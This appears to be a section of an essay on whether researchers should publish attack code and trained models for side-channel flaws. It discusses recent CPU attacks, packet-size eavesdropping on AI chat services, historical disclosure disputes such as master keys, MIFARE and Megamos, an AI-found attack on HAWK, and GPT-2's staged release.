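SKYFALL attacks *confidential computing*, which is meant to keep a cloud customer's data secret even from the company that runs the server. Cloud companies divide a server into virtual machines with a program called a *hypervisor*. AMD's SEV-SNP feature encrypts each virtual machine's memory and restricts access to it, to stop a dishonest hypervisor from reading it. A team at ETH Zurich and Google found that the processor leaves some of a virtual machine's data in its cache, where the hypervisor can recover it through a timing side channel. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team extracted a disk-encryption key from a test machine.

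The project's page, *SKYFALL*, links to the paper and the code. Only someone who already controls the hypervisor can use the code. That rules out most criminals, but not a dishonest cloud operator, an intruder who has taken over the server, or a government that can compel the operator, all of whom SEV-SNP is supposed to keep out.

*Branch Target Reuse* (2026), by VUSec, a security group at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, presents attacks that need much less access. They target just-in-time compilers, which translate a program into processor instructions while it runs. When such a compiler replaces old instructions with new ones, the processor may still act on predictions it made for the old ones. The paper describes two complete attacks on the Linux kernel and more limited experiments on Firefox and on Oracle's GraalVM, a system for running programs in several languages.

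OpenNET's *BTR* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that code for both Linux attacks is on GitHub. The attacks read only eight bytes a second on an Intel machine, but that is enough to obtain the administrator's scrambled password in three to five minutes on a standard Ubuntu system. An attacker would first have to run a program on the machine, then unscramble the password or use it some other way.

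The other two cases concern newer families of processor. RISC-V is an open standard that any company can use to design chips. In 2018 the body behind it announced that no RISC-V chip then on the market was vulnerable to Spectre or Meltdown. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that researchers at the German centre CISPA and at KU Leuven demonstrated all the major Spectre variants on chips from SiFive and T-Head, and read kernel memory on one chip at 338 bytes a second.

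LoongLeak affects processors from the Chinese company Loongson. CISPA researchers found that an ordinary program can read data that other programs or the operating system left in the cache, even from inside a virtual machine. SC Media's *Loongson processors vulnerable to LoongLeak cache attack* (2026) lists disk-encryption keys and password hashes (the scrambled form in which computers store passwords) among the data at risk.

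| Case | Made public | Notice before publication | Released | Fix and its cost | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre and Meltdown | 3 January 2018 | Seven months | Papers and example code | System and microcode updates, some loss of speed, faulty first versions | Patches, after telling selected partners |
| SKYFALL | November 2026 | At least three months | Paper and code | Microcode, which customers get through their server maker | AMD issued microcode and planned firmware |
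| Branch Target Reuse | 29 September 2026 | At least two months for Linux | Paper and two working Linux attacks | Software updates; Linux clears all cores' predictions when it reuses certain memory | Chip makers left the fix to software; Linux and Oracle made one |
| Spectre on RISC-V | August 2026 | Vendors told in advance | Paper, at a conference that requires artefacts by default | Some Linux patches; other defences still to build | SiFive and T-Head are addressing the findings |
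| LoongLeak | August 2026 | No software fix to wait for | Website with proofs of concept | New hardware, or switching off hyperthreading | Loongson corrected the flaw in its 3A6000 model |

Kovacs (2026) gives the date for Branch Target Reuse in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*. The Linux developers had announced the flaw's CVE number on 25 July, about two months before then, so people who followed kernel changes closely could again learn of it before the public did. The RISC-V paper appeared at USENIX Security 2026, according to *ProcReverser* (2026), which studies how to work out a processor's undocumented behaviour.

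Of these releases, LoongLeak is the hardest to justify by the usual argument that a fix is ready. According to a research digest by the security firm zkSecurity, the LoongLeak website includes proofs of concept alongside advice on protection. Owners of affected chips can protect themselves immediately by switching off *hyperthreading*, which lets one processor core run two programs at once, but they lose some of the machine's capacity. The proofs of concept let owners confirm that the change works, but they also help anyone with an account on an unprotected machine to attack it.

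Few people outside China use Loongson's chips, so the damage abroad should be limited. But SC Media notes that the Chinese government's preference for domestic technology may have put vulnerable machines in public offices, and that exploitation would be difficult to detect. Ledger withheld its technique for attacking Trezor wallets, which was cheap to carry out and had no fix. The Loongson researchers published their attack, even though it runs in software and costs even less to repeat. Loongson owners can change a setting in response, but academic custom probably explains part of the difference in disclosure.

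The RISC-V work found that Spectre attacks designed for Intel and Arm chips could be adapted to RISC-V, but the software defences developed for those chips could not simply be copied, because RISC-V chips vary too much and lack the interfaces that let software check which protections a processor has. Eight years of published attacks had therefore given attackers a better starting point on RISC-V chips than defenders. Chip designers could also learn from those attacks what to guard against, and SiFive and T-Head could have tested for Spectre before selling their products.

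### How far a fix has to travel

AMD's microcode fix for SKYFALL is dated 12 August, but not every server had it by November. The Hacker News reports that AMD planned to give server makers the accompanying firmware in November, and makers of embedded chips their fixes later. Each server maker then has to prepare an update for its own machines, and each customer has to install it. The attack code was therefore public while companies were still distributing the fix.

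The gap between the release of attack code and the fix is clearer for Mior, an attack on SEV-SNP that became public in the same week. Mior corrupts the feature's start-up rather than reading a side channel, and it worked in all 1,000 attempts in its main test. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the page of the ETH Zurich project that found the attack, provides both the paper and the source code, while AMD planned to send the platform firmware to server makers only in December. Mior also requires control of the server's start-up software, so again few people can use it. Even so, publishing the source a few weeks later would have done the researchers little harm.

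Cloud customers may also have to act to apply a fix. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) describes three side-channel flaws in recent AMD server chips. Customers renting affected virtual machines had to update the operating system, then stop and restart the machine. A company that runs a shop or a hospital system on one may delay the restart until a quiet night, and one that misses the notice may not restart for months.

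Processor embargoes last longer than the 93 to 137 days in the wallet cases. The Hacker News reported that AMD learned in June 2024 of the Transient Scheduler Attacks, the flaws that SKYFALL builds on. They became public on 8 July 2025. Fabricked, an earlier attack by some of the Mior team, was reported to AMD in August 2025 and published in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. AMD had patches for StackWarp in July 2025, according to SecurityWeek, and the paper came out in January 2026. Fabricked and StackWarp are not side-channel attacks, but they show the schedule that AMD and university teams now follow.

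The long embargoes make sense when the fix has to pass through several companies. But the owners of the machines, who most need to hurry, are usually the last to learn why. The updates reach them months before the explanation does, often labelled as routine. In the formula given earlier, the fixed share f grows slowly while the flaw is secret, and publication probably speeds it up. None of these vendors has published the share of its customers who had installed the fix when the code came out, so we can't tell whether the embargoes were long enough.

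### Who checks the fixes

Researchers have a good reason to publish code for an attack that a vendor says it has fixed, because the code lets others test the fix, and fixes are often incomplete. *SpecIBT* (2026), which proposes a defence with a mathematical proof, notes that even the Linux kernel is still sometimes vulnerable to Spectre attacks after years of work by many developers. It attributes this to coding mistakes, poor trade-offs between security and speed, and overly optimistic assumptions about attackers' abilities.

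SKYFALL combined a new discovery about AMD's cache with gaps in the fixes for the earlier Transient Scheduler Attacks. Those fixes had removed the known routes to the data, but the processor still left data behind in situations they did not cover.

A second example is Intel's barrier against Spectre, which is supposed to make the processor discard its earlier predictions so that one program cannot influence another. *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* (Wikner, 2024) described an attack showing that, on two Intel designs, faulty microcode caused the barrier to leave some predictions in place. The flaw matters beyond those chips because the Linux fix for Branch Target Reuse relies on the same kind of barrier, and any defence built on an incomplete barrier is weaker than its designers believed.

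Checking a fix can also reveal a new flaw. Johannes Wikner, then at ETH Zurich, was examining Intel's protections against Retbleed, a Spectre attack he had helped discover. SciTechDaily reports that he noticed an odd signal from the cache that appeared whether the protections were on or off. His colleague Sandro Rüegge traced it to a separate class of flaw, and Intel has since issued protections against that too.

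These cases are strong evidence for letting outsiders study fixes, but weaker evidence for publishing attack code, because the people who found the holes were specialists with their own tools. Wikner would have had the Retbleed code even if nobody had published it, and ETH Zurich took part in both the original work on Transient Scheduler Attacks and SKYFALL. A detailed paper might have been enough for other specialists, just as the fix alone was enough for Bosman in 2018.

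Most less expert defenders only want to know whether an update has arrived. In January 2018 a volunteer released spectre-meltdown-checker, a script that tells the owner of a Linux machine which protections it has. The script looks for known fixes without running an attack, so it does not help attackers, and it warns that it cannot guarantee the machine is secure. However, it takes an attack to find out that a fix does not work properly, so the script would have missed Intel's faulty barrier, which was present but defective.

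The obvious compromise is to release a detector on the first day and the full attack later. A detector can show that a machine leaks data without collecting anything useful from another program. The *uGen* tests were close to this, since they collected no real secrets. The Linux exploits for Branch Target Reuse go much further, finding and extracting a real password hash. That proves to sceptics that the attack is practical, but an administrator does not need it to check a kernel update.

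### When the vendor won't issue a fix

Researchers and vendors sometimes disagree about whether there is anything to fix. Bada (2026), in *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET*, reported that two MIT researchers had bypassed Spectre protections on Intel and AMD processors by using the brief interval between the processor's clean-up and its next use. They read the Linux password file in 18 minutes. AMD issued a correction, while Intel paid a bounty instead.

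AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* responds to researchers who spied on confidential virtual machines using features that divide up cache and memory traffic. AMD considers these techniques outside what SEV-SNP promises to prevent, and offers advice on writing safer code instead of a fix. SKYFALL involves the same attacker, a dishonest hypervisor, but AMD did fix that leak. A customer reading only the phrase "confidential computing" could not tell that AMD treats one leak as a defect and not the other.

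Publication helps most in such disputes. Customers can switch off a feature, rewrite sensitive programs or choose another supplier, but only if they know about the leak, and a demonstration is hard for the vendor to dismiss as theoretical. But a vendor that has refused to act won't fix anyone's machine, so f stays near zero and a polished exploit adds risk for all the customers who do nothing. A paper with a convincing demonstration, and code available on request, would be nearly as useful in the dispute as releasing the exploit openly.

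### Reading the shape of an encrypted chat

Online services can change much faster than processors, and the attacks on them are closer to the trained models that this subject began with. Encryption hides a message's contents but not the size or timing of the packets that carry it. AI chat services reveal more than most websites because they usually send an answer while the model is still writing it, in pieces called *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. If each packet carries one token, the packet's size reveals the token's length.

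In March 2024, Roy Weiss and three colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel showed in *What Was Your Prompt?* that these lengths can be enough to recover text. They trained a language model to translate sequences of lengths into likely sentences, using earlier sentences as context and examples of the target assistant's style. The model accurately reconstructed 29% of the answers and identified the topic of 55%. An eavesdropper can do this without breaking the encryption and needs only to see the traffic, as an internet provider or someone on the same wireless network can.

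Weiss and his colleagues released nearly everything, including the code, the dataset and the fine-tuned models. Providers had a simple fix that did not require users to install anything. On the day the research became public, Cloudflare, which runs AI models for other companies, announced that it had begun adding a random amount of filler to each message so that packet size no longer matched token length.

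The filler did not end these attacks, and not every service had it. In November 2025 Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft published *Whisper Leak*, an attack that works on more services than the 2024 one. It uses the sizes and timing of the packets in an answer to detect whether the user asked about one chosen topic, rather than trying to reconstruct sentences. The topic in their tests was the legality of money laundering. They trained classifiers for 28 models from the main providers, and most separated the topic from other questions almost perfectly.

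Such results can mislead when the topic is rare, because even a few false alarms in a thousand would outnumber the real cases. McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering. For many of the models, every conversation the classifier flagged was about money laundering, though it caught only 5–20% of the conversations on that topic. A government that wanted a list of people to investigate could accept missing the rest. However, the tests used the researchers' own questions and recordings, and real users phrase questions less neatly, switch topics and share connections.

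Microsoft published the code for collecting traffic, the trained models and a demonstration that scores a recorded conversation. It had been telling providers about the flaw since June 2025, and OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft itself had put protections in place by the time of publication. OpenAI adds a field of random text of varying length to its streamed answers, Microsoft's Azure service does much the same, and Mistral introduced a similar parameter. The extra text slightly increases traffic. According to OpenAI's documentation, developers can turn it off to save bandwidth if they trust the network, so an app's users may be unprotected even though the provider offers the protection.

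Microsoft said it had verified that the change to Azure reduced the attack to a level that was no longer a practical risk. Azure is Microsoft's own product, so an independent test would be more convincing, and the released code makes one fairly easy. The case for releasing code is stronger here than it was for processors, because an outsider with an ordinary account can rerun the attack on any service whenever the provider changes something, without a specialist's knowledge of undocumented hardware. *Whisper Leak* found that adding random filler, sending several tokens together and inserting dummy packets each weakened the attack but did not stop it completely, so these defences need regular checking.

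Users also gained from the public advice, which was to avoid sensitive subjects on untrusted networks, use a virtual private network to hide from local observers which service they were using, or choose a provider that had added protection. None of these steps requires the code or the weights.

### Why weights for a changing service go stale

The trained models go out of date faster than anything else in these releases. Each classifier learns what answers on a topic look like when they come from one AI model, through one service, over one type of network. Padding changes the packet sizes, and sending tokens in groups or using a faster server changes the timing. A new AI model writes longer or shorter answers in a different style, and the leading providers now replace their models several times a year. The 2024 attack was especially vulnerable to model changes because it depended on the target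 model's habits of phrasing.

Older research on *website fingerprinting* gives an idea of how quickly a classifier can become outdated. Website fingerprinting means guessing which website somebody is visiting from the pattern of encrypted traffic, usually over the anonymity network Tor. In 2014 Marc Juarez and colleagues found that one classifier's accuracy fell below 50% in under ten days because the websites had changed their content, even though nobody was trying to defend against it. AI services may change less from day to day than a news site's front page, so the figure is only a rough guide to how long a chat classifier would last.

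An attacker can easily collect new training data by asking the service questions and recording the answers as they arrive, whereas an outsider attacking a secure element may have no way to obtain a chip with a known key. Published weights for an attack on a chat service save a competent eavesdropper perhaps days or weeks of work. The code is more useful because it still works after the service changes, but the most plausible users of such an attack, state agencies and internet providers, could write it themselves.

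Old weights can still work against encrypted traffic that an eavesdropper recorded before the fix, because the provider cannot change the packet sizes in those recordings. Once the provider has changed its format and retired the AI model, nobody can easily collect new training data that match the recordings. Weights from the right period would then be scarce, and so more useful to anyone attacking stored conversations, though they would not work on new ones. Researchers who want others to test current defences can release the code without these weights, since testers will have to train on current traffic anyway.

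## Precedents from other security fields

Researchers began publishing trained side-channel models only around 2018, so few of the consequences have had time to appear. Locksmiths, software companies, card makers and cryptographers have argued over similar releases, in some cases for much longer. How much side-channel researchers can learn from these cases depends on what became public, who could repair the weakness, and what the repair cost.

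### Locks and master keys

In 1851 Alfred Charles Hobbs, an American locksmith visiting London for the Great Exhibition, opened two locks that the British public thought nobody could pick. The first, by Chubb, took him less than half an hour. The second, by Bramah, had been in the maker's window for decades with an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could open it. It took Hobbs 51 hours, spread over about two weeks. Few people could have done the same. Only the makers could design something better, and owners who wanted it had to buy a new lock.

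Some people accused Hobbs of helping burglars. He replied in an 1853 book, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze quotes at length (Blaze, in *Is it harmful to discuss security vulnerabilities?*). "Rogues are very keen in their profession," Hobbs wrote, and they already knew more about picking locks than honest people could teach them, but customers didn't know about it. He compared his critics to people who had objected that newspaper reports about adulterated milk would teach milkmen a practice they already knew.

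In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, Hobbs was saying that counterfactual possession was high among thieves and low among customers. That is plausible for common locks but harder to believe for the Bramah, which took Hobbs, one of the best lock-pickers alive, 51 hours to open. Hobbs also had a commercial interest, because he later made and sold locks in London, much as Ledger sells wallets while breaking those of its rivals.

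A century later, locksmiths preferred secrecy. The standard manual on opening safes, published in 1953, advised readers to destroy the book once they were proficient. Some readers kept theirs, so copies survive.

Blaze's work at AT&T's research laboratory was a harder test of Hobbs's argument. He found that anyone with the key to one lock in a master-keyed building, such as an office or a dormitory, could make the master key that opens every door. In *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability*, Blaze (2003) warned that this took little skill and left no evidence. He had finished the research the previous autumn and privately given the details to lock specialists, police and security professionals. He went public in January because there were signs that the details were already spreading underground.

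The only complete remedy Blaze knew of was to replace the system with one that had no master key, at each building owner's expense. Cheaper measures could limit the damage, such as keeping the individual keys in a locked cabinet or giving each floor its own master so that a forged key opened fewer doors. Locks with "restricted" blank keys helped less than they seemed to, because unofficial suppliers sold many of the blanks.

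The New York Times reported the flaw on the front page of its business section, and angry locksmiths wrote to Blaze. In *Keep it secret, stupid!*, Blaze (2003) recalls that most of them called him both a moron, because everybody already knew the method, and irresponsible, because it was too dangerous to publish. The first complaint had some basis, since Robert Darlington, a former locksmith, wrote on a security mailing list that the techniques were more than 100 years old and taught in a standard trade course. By Blaze's account, the industry had known for over half a century without warning its customers, and better designs had failed in the market because buyers saw no reason to pay for them. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Locks and Full Disclosure*, adds that locksmiths preferred secrecy because they believed it made the locks more secure.

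Hobbs's description fitted master keys well, because criminals could learn the method from one another while lock buyers didn't know about it. But a front-page story also reaches people who had never heard of the method, such as a tenant with a grudge. Blaze gives no burglary figures from before or after publication, and a burglar with a forged master key leaves no evidence that police could count.

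In this case, as in a physical side-channel attack, the attacker has to get close to the device, the victim may never notice, and no update can repair what is already installed. The main difference is that Blaze's readers needed a metal file and a few blank keys to carry out the attack, whereas a reader of Roche's report on EUCLEAK needs a laboratory. Blaze's paper therefore contained a complete attack, and he had no equivalent of code or weights to withhold while still warning people how serious the flaw was.

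### Software deadlines and public attack tools

In the 1990s many researchers posted software flaws on public mailing lists, sometimes with working attack code, often because vendors had ignored private reports. Once a vendor had written a patch, it could send it to every customer at little extra cost. Over the next two decades most researchers moved to coordinated disclosure with a deadline. CERT/CC, the American coordination centre, adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000, and Google's Project Zero popularized a 90-day deadline after 2014.

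The lawyer Robert Carolina and the cryptographer Kenneth Paterson explained the custom in a 2013 paper, which the law blog barnoldlaw (2013) reproduces in part. Researchers typically wait six weeks before publishing a software flaw and six months before publishing a hardware flaw. They may wait longer if the impact is very serious and there is no simple fix. The finder sets the publication date at the start and keeps to it. Carolina and Paterson argue that without a fixed date, companies in a long supply chain would delay because none has a strong reason to act.

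Disclosure deadlines changed software practice because vendors could usually meet them, but chip makers often cannot. Kraken and Roche both published sooner than the six months that Carolina and Paterson call usual for hardware, but waiting the full period would not have replaced the chips people already had.

According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, some companies, including Mozilla, Dropbox and Tesla, have made legally enforceable commitments to act on vulnerability reports within a defined period. EFF still objects to companies controlling when others may publish embarrassing information about them, and says the worst companies use anti-hacking and copyright laws to silence researchers.

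A disclosure deadline doesn't prevent somebody from building a tool that lets unskilled people exploit a flaw once it is public. H. D. Moore released Metasploit, the best-known collection of such tools, in 2003. It gives hundreds of attacks a common interface, so a tester can run one without having written or fully understood it.

Critics say that Metasploit is as convenient for criminals as it is for defenders. They can point out that attackers use most of the flaws that have a Metasploit module, and that attacks tend to start earlier when code comes out before the patch. Metasploit's supporters can reply that module writers and criminals favor the same flaws, that full disclosure did not raise the total number of attacks in Mitra and Ransbotham's data, and that defenders can use public code to write detection rules.

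Neither side can show what would have happened to the same flaws without Metasploit. Its supporters make a good practical argument, though, that an administrator who has installed a patch can run the Metasploit module against their own server to see whether the attack still works, which is more convincing than checking a version number.

ChipWhisperer is the nearest equivalent to Metasploit in hardware security, but the comparison suggests that it does less good and less harm. A criminal can aim one Metasploit module at thousands of servers in an afternoon, whereas a ChipWhisperer user has to obtain and open each device. Defenders also benefit less, because a server's owner can patch a vulnerability as soon as a test finds it, while the owner of a leaky card can only stop using it. The people who can act on a ChipWhisperer result are mostly engineers whose products are not yet on sale.

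### A transit card and a car key in court

Judges have twice decided whether university researchers could publish an attack on a chip that millions of people carried. A Dutch court allowed publication in 2008, and an English court blocked it in 2013.

The first case concerned the MIFARE Classic, a chip made by the Dutch company NXP and used in building access cards around the world, the Dutch transit card and London's Oyster card. Bart Jacobs's group at Radboud University in Nijmegen demonstrated its weaknesses in March 2008. The university says it told the Dutch government and NXP immediately and in confidence, and withheld the details from the public (Radboud University, 2008). In June it sent NXP the paper that the group planned to present in Spain in October, and in July NXP went to court.

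NXP had introduced a better chip that year, but it could not repair the cards already in use, which transit companies and building owners would have to replace. NXP expected this to take months for some customers and years for others, according to EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip*. NXP's director, Fred Rausch, said the company had wanted to prevent large-scale cloning and needed time for extra security measures (DutchNews' *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (2008)). But NXP declined Radboud's offer to let an arbitrator choose the publication date, the Dutch trade magazine Computable reported before the hearing.

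On 18 July the court in Arnhem refused to block publication of the paper. It held that a ban would violate the researchers' freedom of expression under the European Convention on Human Rights, and that the university had acted with due care. The court also found that any damage to NXP came from "the production and sale of a chip that appears to have shortcomings", as quoted in Silicon Semiconductor.

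That finding is about who was to blame, not whether cardholders were safer. A ban would probably have protected them very little, because Karsten Nohl had worked on breaking the chip's secret cipher the year before, so at least one other group already knew a good deal about it. The Radboud paper came out that October, and within two years London was issuing new Oyster cards with a stronger chip. The paper deserves only part of the credit, since transit companies had by then heard about the weakness from several sources.

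The English case concerned Megamos Crypto, a chip inside the keys of many Audi, Fiat, Honda, Volkswagen and Volvo cars. The engine should not start unless the car recognises the chip. Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2015), in *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, found three ways to recover the chip's secret key. They began studying it after local police told them that thieves were taking cars by methods nobody could explain. Their paper contained the full cipher, and they also wrote an open-source library for communicating with the chip. An owner could use the library to lock the chip's memory against one of the attacks, but the library could also eavesdrop on a key and imitate it.

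Car makers could have prevented two of the three attacks by configuring the chip properly. The third exploited the cipher itself, so only a different chip would prevent it. Verdult and colleagues estimated that a better chip would add no more than a dollar to the cost of a new car, which might sell for $50,000. Replacing the parts in a car already on the road would cost far more.

In November 2012, nine months before they were due to present the paper at USENIX Security, the researchers told EM Microelectronic, the chip's Swiss maker, about the flaw. Volkswagen learned of it only on 23 May 2013 and sued. On 25 June Mr Justice Birss granted an interim injunction, weighing academic free speech against "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars", as Communications of the ACM reported. He dismissed the researchers' talk of responsible disclosure as a "mantra". Roel Verdult still spoke at the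 conference that August but could not discuss the flaw.

English judges are supposed to be "exceedingly slow" to grant such an order unless the claimant will probably win at trial, according to York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al*. Birss thought Volkswagen or Thales, the company behind the cipher, would probably win. He doubted that the researchers had learned the cipher legitimately. They had extracted it from Tango Programmer, a publicly available €1,000 product for making car keys.

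The same fact undermines the security argument for the injunction. According to Bitdefender, a version of the software containing the cipher had been on the internet since 2009, and the court heard that a laboratory could work the cipher out from the chip for about €50,000. A professional gang of car thieves could afford either. Carolina and Paterson also criticised the judge's definition of responsible disclosure, which left out the publication date that the researcher sets in advance. This omission made the researchers' refusal of a further delay look obstinate, although they had already waited three months longer than usual.

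Volkswagen had a fair complaint, since it got far less notice than EM Microelectronic. Telling a component's maker about a flaw does not guarantee that the companies using the component find out. Many smaller cloud companies were unprepared for Spectre and Meltdown for the same reason.

The paper finally appeared in August 2015 without one sentence that described a component of the cipher. By then, as Verdult and colleagues understood it, measures had been taken against the two attacks that relied on poor configuration. Cars last much longer than two years, so most of those with the weak cipher were probably still on the road.

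The court's location may have mattered as much as the researchers' conduct. According to a later Computable article, the Dutch court refused to ban the MIFARE paper partly because Radboud had followed responsible disclosure rules. Volkswagen could sue in England because one of the three researchers had since moved to a university there. Carolina and Paterson feared that the English ruling would make foreign researchers wary of British partners and discourage newcomers from entering the field. Park and Thomas's *Above the Parapets* (2026), a study of researchers' experiences of legal risk, concludes that overbroad anti-hacking laws discourage good-faith security research.

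These two are the closest precedents to publishing a side-channel attack on a product. Both involved cheap chips that nobody could update, a design the maker kept secret, and attackers who had to get near the victim's card or key. But a published cipher transfers better than trained weights, because the cipher is identical in every copy of the chip, while weights trained on one copy may fail on another.

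The Megamos paper, published with one sentence missing, is also a precedent for publishing nearly everything. Ledger similarly described its attack on the Tangem card but left out where to aim the laser. Ledger's omission probably protects more, because only people who had done the laboratory work knew that spot, while the Megamos cipher was included in another product that was on sale.

### HAWK: an attack on something nobody used

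Cryptographers invite attacks on their designs before anyone relies on them. HAWK, a method for signing digital messages, was meant to resist future quantum computers. Its designers included researchers at Leiden University and CWI, the Dutch national mathematics institute (Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026)). They entered it in a competition run by NIST, the American standards institute, where it survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

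On 28 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced an attack that roughly halves HAWK's effective key size. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The one researcher who worked with the model acted mostly as a project manager and was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

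The model built on work by Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, who had shown that an attacker who found a certain hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics could reduce the problem to one of about half the size. They did not know how to find such a symmetry, but the model found a way. The accompanying paper, *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026), proves that the method works. The Hacker News (2026) gives the effect on each key size.

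| Version | Estimated work to break it before | Estimated work after |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a practice target | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

The estimates for the two larger versions count elementary logic operations, so they cannot be compared directly with the first row. Even with the attack, breaking either version is far beyond any computer. The practice target is now about 67 million times easier to break than its designers expected.

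Anthropic published the paper and a program that breaks HAWK-256 in under four hours on a large server. The program rejects keys of any other size, but this doesn't hinder defenders, because the program could not have broken larger keys anyway. Only the designers could repair the scheme. Anthropic had told them about the attack in June, and they withdrew HAWK from the competition on 29 July. Doubling the key size would have restored the security but made HAWK uncompetitive. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no customer had to replace it.

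The announcement also showed how useful working code can be for checking a result. Anthropic published a second attack, on a version of the AES cipher weakened to seven of its ten rounds. It needs too much data for anyone to run in full, and two of the company's researchers spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was right. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify because it runs from beginning to end.

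This supports releasing full code for attacks on designs that are still under review. Standaert wants side-channel research to work the same way, with open designs that researchers can break without endangering anyone. An attack on a chip already in use is very different, because the maker can't withdraw the chip overnight. Anthropic asks what researchers should do if a model breaks a cipher that people depend on, and thinks academia, government and industry will have to work out an answer together.

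The price is the more worrying part of the precedent. A non-specialist with $100,000 took 60 hours to find an attack that expert reviewers had missed for two years, and pirates have been willing to spend a hundred times as much on a single chip. Keeping quiet about a flaw in a published design is therefore less likely to keep it unknown. However, the HAWK attack needed only published mathematics and computing time, so it is weak evidence of how quickly a model could find a leak that shows up only in measurements.

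### Staged release of AI models

AI companies have borrowed the language of disclosure for releases of their own models. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write plausible text, but withheld the weights of the larger versions because it feared they would be used to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. It then released them in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

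No vendor could issue a fix. As Shevlane and Dafoe point out, the weakness was people's habit of trusting what they read, which would be hard to change. Websites could try to detect machine-written text. But researchers at the University of Washington built a similar model, Grover, and found that after they discarded the articles their detector caught, the rest were harder to spot unless the detector was trained on many new examples.

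Two master's students at Brown University soon rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version. They wanted to show that partial release was futile because a malicious group could easily do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, also thought a delay of several months was too long, since software researchers often wait only about a month. OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 that November.

The students proved that skilled people with enough computing power could replace the withheld weights. Many would-be spammers had neither the skill nor the computing power, but they no longer needed them once the students posted their copy. Shevlane and Dafoe ask researchers not to justify a release by saying that someone else will publish soon, but in this case someone else did publish, specifically to show that others would. One laboratory's decision to withhold a model works only until a capable outsider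 disagrees and releases a copy.

The Grover team published its code and dataset but at first gave the weights of its larger models only to researchers who asked by email. It released them to everyone several months later. USENIX now recommends a similar arrangement for sensitive artefacts.

The closest side-channel match to GPT-2 is a network trained on public traces such as those in ASCAD. Others can retrain it, just as two students replicated GPT-2 using similar text gathered from the web. A network trained on a manufacturer's private samples would be much harder to replace, because others don't have those samples.

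Instead of delaying the release of the weights, a developer could also leave material on cyberattacks out of the training data. The protection might not last once the weights were public, because anyone could download them and train the model on the omitted material, much of which is on the open web. A model that programs well could probably also work out some of that material on its own. Researchers who leave attack code out of a paper face a similar problem, because some of their readers now have an AI model that can write it.
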